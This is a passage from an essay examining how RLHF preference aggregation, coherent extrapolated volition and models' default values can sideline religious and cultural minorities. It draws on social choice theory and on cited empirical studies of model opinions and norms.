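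These protections are less secure than they look. Two days after writing the original essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about strength and agreement might not belong in the starting design, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the design with a better one. He now saw them mainly as features that people might choose once the process was running. A minority would then depend on the extrapolated majority to grant it the protection.

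They also work best when the majority's dislike is weak. Arbital's article considers a world in which 90 percent of people, even after reflection, would want to own artificial people as slaves and would enjoy it enough to outweigh the minority's strong objection. As a safeguard, the article suggests separately extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors and letting them approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of anyone's reasoning that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This might stop a cruel majority, but only the contributors would have a veto, and the members of a desert monastery are unlikely to be among them.

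A small cruel group could be dangerous as well. One version of CEV would settle disputes in an imaginary parliament, where representatives of different people's values bargain. If they fail to agree, a person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 99 percent of possible dictators would create a world worth +1 to you, and the other 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. Choosing a dictator at random is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to you. You would do better to accept almost any bargain that avoided this, even one that gave the cruel 1 percent all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell.

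In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's article in which he credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg, accepted it, and agreed that the bargaining should not start from such a lottery. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. That would protect people from the preferences that Carlsmith calls meddling. It would also require a rule for when a preference refers to someone, because a wish that there were no monasteries, for example, mentions no particular monk.

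#### Whether reflection brings people together

The hope that informed people would see the worth of strange lives assumes that reflection leads people to the same view. CEV does not depend on this. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and Arbital's article also allows that people's extrapolated wishes may conflict. After learning everything about convent life, one person might come to admire it and another might think it an even greater waste than before. In that case, CEV would at least leave the nuns in peace, but it would not make the second person value what they do.

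If disagreement is going to last, designers could plan for it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, but they recognise that a system built on one hidden idea of the good life would be paternalistic. They recommend letting communities customise their systems, adapting those systems continually, and having many legitimate centres share oversight instead of one company or moral authority.

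One difficulty with this approach is that some moral disagreements ended because one side was wrong. Yudkowsky's example is that, not long ago, Black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus. A designer who treated segregation as one community's custom would have deferred to the people who imposed it. Local control also raises Okin's question of who speaks for a group. If a community's elders configure the chatbot, a daughter who asks it about leaving the community may get the elders' answer. Some protections therefore have to be ones the community can't change, and people will disagree about those too.

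#### What follows for today's models

CEV cannot be used to defend any system now in use. Arbital's article says it is too difficult for a first attempt at an AI smarter than humans, and suitable only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated goal. Yudkowsky's advice for people helping a friend is more useful here. He says they should not act on a guess about the friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as parents and children, and would apply different precautions to a superintelligence.

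A chatbot today is closer to the friend. When it concludes that the believer would choose university if they understood what they were giving up, it is guessing, and the values it learned in training probably influence the guess. It would do better to ask the believer and accept the answer.

### Humans aligned with ants

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* gives a reason to doubt that a much more capable system would solve this by guessing better. People cannot easily imagine options beyond human imagination, so Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

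In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans do not know what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, so they could not have forbidden one in advance.

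In the next three memoirs, humans face tighter limits. In the first, they may study the world but perform only familiar tasks, so they identify a deadly fungus and go on building bridges. In the second, they may only give information, and they cannot explain infection to an ant. In the third, they may act on their knowledge, but only in ways an ant would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

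In the sixth memoir, the ants' way of life is sacred. Humans fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it, but they may not alter the structure of an ant hill or move any ants into space, even if the ants might have liked to go. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Following its best theory, engineers send some ants away at close to the speed of light so that the ants can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The council is divided on whether ants would want this.

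Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. The council's problem is much like that of extrapolating volition. An ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no fact about what it would want. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants. Conitzer adds that people might be more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective moral truths for it to discover, but philosophers have not settled whether such truths exist.

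The thought experiment concerns the gap between humanity and a superintelligence. The gap between a chatbot and an Amish farmer is different in kind, and the farmer can explain his life, correct a mistake and refuse an offer. A model therefore has much less excuse than the council for inferring, without asking him, what he would want if he were better informed. The sacred ant hill example applies more directly. A guardian can fail a community by preserving it exactly as outsiders imagine it, and an Amish farmer who asks for help with solar panels should not get a lecture on Amish tradition.

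### Whether people can choose another model

The fourth premise concerns what a system does with its standard. The natural objection is that nobody has to use a model whose standard counts against how they live. A church can give a model its own instructions, and a user can ask for a religious perspective or go to another company. Laukkonen and colleagues consider this kind of choice important. They distinguish guidance a user has authorised from goals someone else has defined or enforced, and want people to be able to select a system that supports their own ethics.

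Choice helps, especially for people who already know what they want. It helps less for the adult with the university place, who may not yet know whether they want the church's advice or everyone else's. Many people also never choose a model. Laukkonen and colleagues cite figures from 2025 that put Google's AI search summaries at more than two billion users a month in over 200 nations. Someone who looks up how to buy a house may read one of these summaries just because it appears.

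The more serious worry is that a few similar models will serve nearly everyone. ChatGPT's huge audience does not show that its rivals share its values, but there are two reasons to expect some overlap. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's leanings. Companies that want the widest possible market also have a reason to avoid answers most customers would find odd, and they would gain little by catering to a community of a few thousand people.

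Being able to choose between models does least for people who are affected by a model they don't use. The former monk cannot pick the model that screens his job application. Suppose ten employers each have an even chance of rejecting him because of his years in the monastery. If they decide independently, all ten will reject him about once in a thousand times. If they all use the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance that all ten reject him is one half. Human recruiters are prejudiced too, but in different ways, so an applicant rejected by one can try the next. The monk would have to persuade an employer to change models, and an employer that sees only its own shortlist has little reason to suspect a problem.

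## How combining many people's preferences can erase a minority

A developer could recruit raters from every community, count each choice equally, and still release a model that almost never gives the answer a minority needs. This can happen because of the arithmetic that turns many people's choices into one score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, has dealt with this kind of problem since the eighteenth century. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading labs use RLHF, alongside constitutions and other methods, so the theory applies to current systems.

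### Turning choices into one score

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 5 raises it to more than 99 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

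The formula suits people who share one opinion and express it with random error. If they disagree, training still produces a single score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

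*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting reward model ranks answers by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orders must match. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

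A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which can help a minority when a compromise is available. But it doesn't measure how badly anyone needs an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This spares the majority a minor inconvenience, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The chatbot acquires this omissive bias even though nobody involved wished poorer students any harm.

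### Ninety percent against ten

Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer answer A, which urges the believer to go to university, by 1 unit of utility, a measure of how much something matters to a person. The other 10 percent, who know such communities from the inside, prefer answer B, which helps the believer deliberate, by 12 units. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. Majority raters then choose A 73 percent of the time, and minority raters choose it about six times in a million. The share of all choices that goes to A is

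0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.658

To reproduce that share, the reward model must score A ln(0.658 / 0.342) ≈ 0.65 higher than B. Yet B has the higher average utility, at 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 units per rater, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A.

Pooling the choices discards the strength of the minority's preference. A rater can do no more than choose B every time, so a preference of 120 units would have practically the same effect as one of 12. However strongly they felt, minority raters would have to make up about 32 percent of the pool before B got the higher score. If utilities were counted directly, about 8 percent would be enough. Of B's 34 percentage points, 24 come from majority raters who sometimes choose it.

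More data of the same kind would not help. A would also win 66 percent of comparisons if every rater preferred it by 0.65 units, and then it would actually be the better answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Recording who made each choice can help, and Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per rater are enough under certain conditions. If each rater in the example judged two such pairs independently, about 65 percent would choose the same kind of answer twice, compared with 55 percent if everyone had that same mild preference for A.

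The example also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which nobody can check directly. In the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger preference appears as more consistent choices, so a careful rater with little at stake looks the same as one with a great deal at stake. The example also assumes that the raters know what they want, which Ghafouri and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt, and that some of them belong to the minority.

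Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observed this effect experimentally in *MaxMin-RLHF*, though they used GPT-4 in place of human raters. They trained one reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy for it fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the other group rose from 67 to 72 percent.

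### How tuning removes the rarer answer

A model that gave B in 34 percent of its answers would at least match the raters' choices. But tuning pushes the language model towards high scores, and only the penalty for diverging from its starting version restrains it. In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(reward gap / penalty weight). From an even split, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds become

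exp(0.654 / 0.1) ≈ 690

So B appears about once in 700 answers. The minority's answer has now lost frequency as well as intensity.

Correcting one loss does not correct the other. With a penalty weight of 1, the model would give B 34 percent of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it, but the reward model would still rank A higher. If the developer somehow knew everyone's utilities and used their average as the reward, B's reward would be 0.3 higher than A's. Tuning with a weight of 0.1 would then produce B in 95 percent of answers, and the majority would rarely get what it preferred.

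Real training seldom reaches this ideal, and the penalty weight varies, so the figure of 700 is only an illustration. The figure also depends heavily on how consistent the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. A would then win 90 percent of comparisons, and the same tuning would produce B about once in 3.5 billion answers. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. With enough raters per pair, this removes the minority's choices from the data.

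### What Arrow and Sen proved

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues from two classic theorems that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
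- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- If the group puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
- No single person dictates the result.

RLHF violates the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. Then green becomes available. The three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the two rank them red, green, blue. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but the Borda count now gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. A chatbot's advice can similarly depend on which other answers the developer happened to show the raters. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies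 of the same answer, which can also shift the scores.

A reward model used in practice has to score answers that no rater has compared, so it can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because that ranking improves its fit on other comparisons.

Arrow's theorem doesn't explain what happened to answer B. With only two options, majority voting meets all of the theorem's conditions, and A wins. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such guarantees concern the worst case and can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rules is still sensible, because different rules can produce different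 models from the same raters.

Amartya Sen's theorem bears more directly on unusual lives. Suppose a convent has one free place on a week's retreat, which either a believer or a sceptic could take. The sceptic would most like nobody to go, but would rather go himself than see the believer become more devout. The believer would most like the sceptic to go, because it would do him good, but would rather go herself than waste the place. If each decides only whether to go themselves, the sceptic stays at home and the believer goes, even though both would have preferred the sceptic to go.

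Sen proved that no rule can always let at least two people each decide a private matter of their own and always avoid outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative. The conflict in the example arises because each person cares how the other spends a week, which Carlsmith calls a meddling preference. A designer who gives such preferences no weight can leave both people free to choose.

Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot respect the private preferences of more than one rater. This conclusion is too strong, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. In Mishra's classroom example, a student wants to avoid language they consider racist, and a model can respect that without changing its replies to anyone else. Mishra's main illustration, with three statements about a political party, does not produce the conflict, because one of the statements satisfies all of Sen's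 conditions. The theorem matters more when one decision affects several people, as when a model moderates a forum that believers and sceptics share.

### How much benefit is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether pooled training serves people well even on average. They divide the best average utility any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the 90/10 example, the ratio is 1.2 / 0.9, or about 1.33.

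The outcome can be much worse for other populations than in this example. Gölz and colleagues measure utility from 0 to 1 and use β for how consistently raters choose between an answer with utility 0 and one with utility 1. In the example, β is 12. If each rater supplies one anonymous comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, which is 6 here.

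Suppose 95.2 percent of raters prefer answer A by only 0.1 units, and 4.8 percent prefer answer B by 12. Their choices split evenly, although the average benefit of B is six times that of A. If many answers tied in this way, a developer could only guess which one a few people badly needed.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best possible method. Without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β and at most proportional to β². They also constructed cases with the penalty in which the distortion grows exponentially with β. These results apply equally to direct preference optimisation.

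In those cases, raters mostly compare two answers with a third, excellent one that the starting model almost never gives. The scores fit these frequent comparisons well but fit the rare direct comparison between the two answers badly. Tuning cannot make the excellent answer common, so it favors the wrong one of the other two, which benefits a tiny minority and does nothing for the majority. High distortion means that a method wastes potential benefit, and the people who lose out may well be the majority.

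*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the starting model tends to give. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The reply studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. Without a mismatch, this version's distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The reply's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

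This answers the most alarming result, and the reply's subtitle, "RLHF is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", fairly describes what it proves. But a utilitarian aligner maximises average utility, which can be high even when a minority is ignored. The 90/10 example has a distortion of only 1.33, yet answer B almost disappears. If the minority were 5 percent of raters, A would have the higher average utility, 0.95 against 0.6, and a model that never gave answer B would have a distortion of 1, the best possible.

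### Rules meant to protect minorities

#### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a language model to serve its worst-served group as well as possible. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each tuning step, the language model learns from the score of the group that is doing worst.

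In a small test with film reviews, the researchers generated choices for a majority that wanted positive text and a minority of 20 percent that wanted short text. Standard RLHF produced positive text that was too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 compared the tuned models' responses with the original model's on behalf of each group. A model tuned on a ten-to-one mixture won 55 percent of comparisons for the majority and 45 percent for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 percent for the majority and 60 percent for the minority. The majority lost nothing, but the groups' wishes were compatible, at least in the film test, whereas answers A and B conflict, so someone has to give something up.

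How much each side gives up depends on a choice that the raters' comparisons cannot settle. Comparisons reveal differences between scores but not their absolute level. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well and make that group look better off. If p is the share of answers that are A, and the penalty is left out, max-min gives three different results for the same preferences:

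| Each group scores zero for | Majority's score | Minority's score | Resulting share of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the answer it likes less | p | 12(1 − p) | 92% |
| an even mixture of answers | p − 0.5 | 12(0.5 − p) | 50% |
| the answer it prefers | −(1 − p) | −12p | 8% |

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures benefit against a random choice between two options, which corresponds to the middle row. The bottom row counts what each group gives up, which comes close to a veto. If the minority claimed to lose 120 units instead of 12, A would fall to one answer in 121. Group size makes no difference, so three raters could have as much influence as 10 percent of the pool if the method recognised them as a group.

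The method probably wouldn't recognise a very small community as a separate group. In the larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues told it to look for two groups, and it sorted every rater correctly, but the groups were equal in size at that stage. A religious order with three raters among thousands would probably be grouped with people who agree with it about most other things. The developer's choice of how many groups to look for can therefore determine whether the method takes a small community into account at all.

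#### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which choose among answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would, on average, beat them in a majority comparison. Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery by training models against each other to produce the answer that raters would prefer. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible worst-case distortion.

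Maximal lotteries work well when majorities contradict one another. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The lottery gives each colour a one-third chance, whereas RLHF would probably settle on one by accident.

But if a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the lottery always chooses that answer, so it doesn't protect a small community that faces a united majority. In the 90/10 example, the believer would get A every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want models to respect majorities. Nash learning also uses a penalty for diverging from the starting model, and that penalty alone would leave B with some share of the answers.

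A random dictatorship picks one rater at random and follows that person's preference, so it would give B in 10 percent of answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. It represents the minority in proportion to its size, but it still ignores how strongly raters hold their preferences, and whether the believer gets useful advice depends on luck. Raters with cruel preferences can also be picked. Yudkowsky accepted this objection to a similar lottery in coherent extrapolated volition.

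#### Separate reward models

A developer could also keep a separate reward model for each group and tune a version of the language model on each. The majority's version would nearly always give A, and the minority's would nearly always give B, so neither group could outvote the other. A developer could also use several reward models without settling on one answer.

Deciding which version a user should get is difficult. If the system waits for users to identify themselves, a believer who asks about university without mentioning their faith gets the majority's version. If it guesses users' beliefs from their names or writing style, it may offer religious advice to someone who wants none.

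Halpern and colleagues report that developers of such methods usually group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices. Demographic groups are easy to describe but include people who disagree with the rest of their group. Groups based on choice patterns may not correspond to any community that could object to how the model represents it. Separate versions of a model also can't help when a decision needs a single verdict, as with a former monk's job application.

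Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to find disagreement without sorting people into groups. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained it on each kind separately, the answers accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores. On the combined data the figure fell to 53 percent, which revealed the conflict even though the data didn't show which standard each rater had used. A developer could use such a model to find answers that divide people, but would still have to find out whether the objectors were defending their own way of life, as nuns might, or attacking someone else's out of bigotry.

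#### Rights that no majority can outvote

Counting how strongly people feel protects a minority only if it is large enough for total utility to favour it. When the minority is 5 percent, total utility favours A even though each minority rater loses 12 units. A right would limit that loss whatever the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average benefit while capping the harm to any person or group, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answer. If nobody could lose more than 6 units on average, A could appear in at most half of the answers. This cap would reduce average utility from 0.95 to 0.775.

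A cap based on reported harm rewards exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences even under an ordinary Borda count. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a rule that removes this incentive by holding a vote on each question and counting only which side each person takes, but in the 90/10 example that rule chooses A. A developer who ignores claims about intensity to avoid exaggeration therefore leaves the minority unprotected. Tying protection to harms that others can check, such as losing a job or custody of a child, would make exaggeration harder, but it would miss losses that only members of a community can feel.

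Giving rights to groups creates another kind of veto. A community's elders might say that any answer explaining how to leave seriously harms the community, and a cap on harm to groups could then keep that answer from a daughter who asked for it. If the protection belongs to each person, the elders can refuse such advice for themselves but not for her. Someone still has to decide which rights to include. Developers can do this themselves or consult the public, for example by looking for principles that otherwise opposed groups both support.

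## Whose values models express by default

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice do not say whose point of view they want, so they get the values the model expresses by default. The mathematics of pooled preferences suggests that these defaults will favour majorities, but it does not show which ones. The majority could be Americans, Reddit users or the developer's own staff. Researchers have investigated this by giving models surveys, moral dilemmas and everyday decisions.

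### Opinions and social norms

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, which put 1,489 questions from American opinion polls to nine models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) reports that no model fully matched the American public, and that the newest ones tuned on human feedback did worst. The models were least representative of people who were over 65, were widowed or often attended religious services. GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues published the same year, compared models with people in many countries. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), the models' answers were most like opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Other early studies called models WEIRD, psychologists' acronym for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, but all these studies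 tested models that are now obsolete.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put 63 questions from two international values surveys to ten later models in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 answers. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Asking for a country's perspective moved the answers towards that country's values more effectively than asking in its language did. But the answers still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from different parts of the world showed much the same pattern.

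Which country a model's default output resembles depends partly on the test. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found that most of eight models, including GPT-5, were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors models produce with and without a culture named in the prompt. For time and death, the default metaphors were closer to the American metaphors than to the Indian ones. For success, they were closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones, and for family they were not clearly closer to any one culture's.

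A larger study suggests why the label "American" can mislead. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey of more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings, and also to rate the behaviours with no society named.

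When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers ranked the actual survey results of all 90 societies by similarity to each model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The defaults therefore resemble the models' predictions for Americans more than Americans' actual ratings, and a default that is American in either sense would do little for an Amish farmer in Ohio.

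The models also predicted differences between societies that were, on average, less than half as large as those in the survey. They were poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary conduct such as talking. None of them found the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic. A model that underestimates how much norms vary is likely to give people everywhere advice that fits the norms it assumes by default.

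### Moral disagreements

Surveys measure general attitudes, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had a model rewrite each post and discarded any that it still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. They then asked ten models for a verdict and a reason on each dilemma, as many times as people had judged it.

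For each dilemma, the researchers compared the share of people who found the conduct acceptable with the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 22 for a panel that combined all the models. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed, but it rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models where people were almost evenly split. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

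Part of this pattern follows from the measure. A model that always answers "acceptable" will be 5 points off when 95 percent of people agree and 45 points off when 55 percent do. A thoughtful person with settled opinions would score just as badly if asked the same question 32 times. But a person advises only a few friends. If a chatbot with a vast audience gives everyone the same verdict on a question that divides people 55 to 45, its advice will hardly reflect a view that nearly half of them hold.

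The models' reasons were less varied than the verdicts might suggest. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models cited into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common kinds made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Nine kinds were on both lists, so the models mostly cited popular values and neglected rarer ones. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. An emphasis on autonomy would help someone who wants to defy convention, but it is a poor basis for understanding a nun who has promised obedience.

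The people in this study were Reddit users who choose to judge strangers, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact gaps may not hold for the general public or for current models.

### Everyday advice

Advice about careers and relationships is closer to the believer's question about university. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each option, and the researchers sorted these 2,288 values into four broad groups: growth and exploration, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

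GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose an option without giving a reason. Chen and colleagues calculated how often each value won against each of the other three and averaged the three rates. For example, if growth won 60 percent of the time against security, 65 percent against connection and 52 percent against achievement, its overall rate would be 59 percent.

Connection had the lowest rate in all three models. Growth had a higher rate than connection and security, but its difference from achievement was not statistically significant. Growth also had a higher rate than connection in each forum separately, although for DeepSeek the difference on the men's forum could have been due to chance. Switching the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged, so the models were not simply picking whichever came first.

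For the believer, university probably counts as growth and staying as connection, so the result suggests that these models would lean towards answer A, which urges the believer to go. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who might also have favoured growth in these dilemmas. The labels are also too broad to show how good each option was. On a friendship forum, for example, the "loyal" choice may mean lending more money to someone who never repays it. Finally, the forced choice left no room for a response like answer B, in which the model helps the believer think the decision through.

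### Political sympathies

Direct questions about politics tend to produce guarded answers, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked indirectly. They told 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own descriptions and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of each person. They then averaged these ratings by the causes and policies associated with each figure.

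The ratings varied with the language and the model's origin. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favourable ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. This is only weak evidence of how they would treat members of a minority, because a model can describe a civil rights leader warmly and still write as if life in a convent is wasted.

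Models from the same country also differed from each other. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were more like Grok, and Meta's were more like Gemini. All these models date from 2024, so these differences may have changed since.

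### Where the defaults come from

A model's default values could come from its training text, its post-training or its developers' decisions. These sources are hard to separate because developers also choose the text and design the post-training.

#### The training text

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, examined which places models choose when a question about culture doesn't name one. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What values shape family life?", translated them into 24 languages, and told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. Between 43 and 78 percent of each model's answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, the most common was Japan for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for one model.

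Models mentioned more countries or regions in languages with more text on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 24 languages. They mentioned an average of 157 in English but only 49 in Hausa, a major West African language. This suggests that the training text matters, although languages that are common on the web are probably common in post-training data too. Eriksson and colleagues similarly suggest that the models did better on kissing and flirting because people may write more openly about cultural differences in those areas.

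A model can mention Japan in an answer about family life without endorsing Japanese values. The study shows only whose lives models use as examples, and it identifies them by country or region, so it cannot show whether a model ever mentions life in a monastery.

#### Post-training

The same researchers compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, using English questions only. Post-training usually increased the number of places mentioned but concentrated the answers on a few of them. For example, Llama 3.1 70B mentioned 117 places before post-training and 174 after, but its score for how evenly it distributed its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.65. That score fell in seven of the eight pairs. The answers shifted towards the United States and Japan even in Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

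OLMo's developers release versions of the models from intermediate stages of training, which makes it possible to see when the shift occurred. Most of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, and later training reversed little of it.

Ziaei found a similar effect on the variety of survey answers. Models read short descriptions of real respondents from 12 countries and predicted how each had answered. Ziaei divided the spread of the predictions by the spread of the real answers, so a score of 1 means the two spreads were equal. The Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 1.22, so its predictions varied more than the real answers. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.59 and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Further training on survey data produced the most accurate model in the study, but its predictions for Nigerians had only 11 percent of the real spread because it predicted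 something close to a typical Nigerian's answers for each respondent.

These results fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training usually preserves the values a model acquired in supervised fine-tuning. In comparisons with base models, however, some of the difference may come from the prompt, because base models only continue text and researchers have to prompt them differently.

#### Developers' decisions

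Post-training can change which country a model favours. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven small base models and their chat versions descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down an aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China even though it was trained mainly on Chinese text. The post-trained chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

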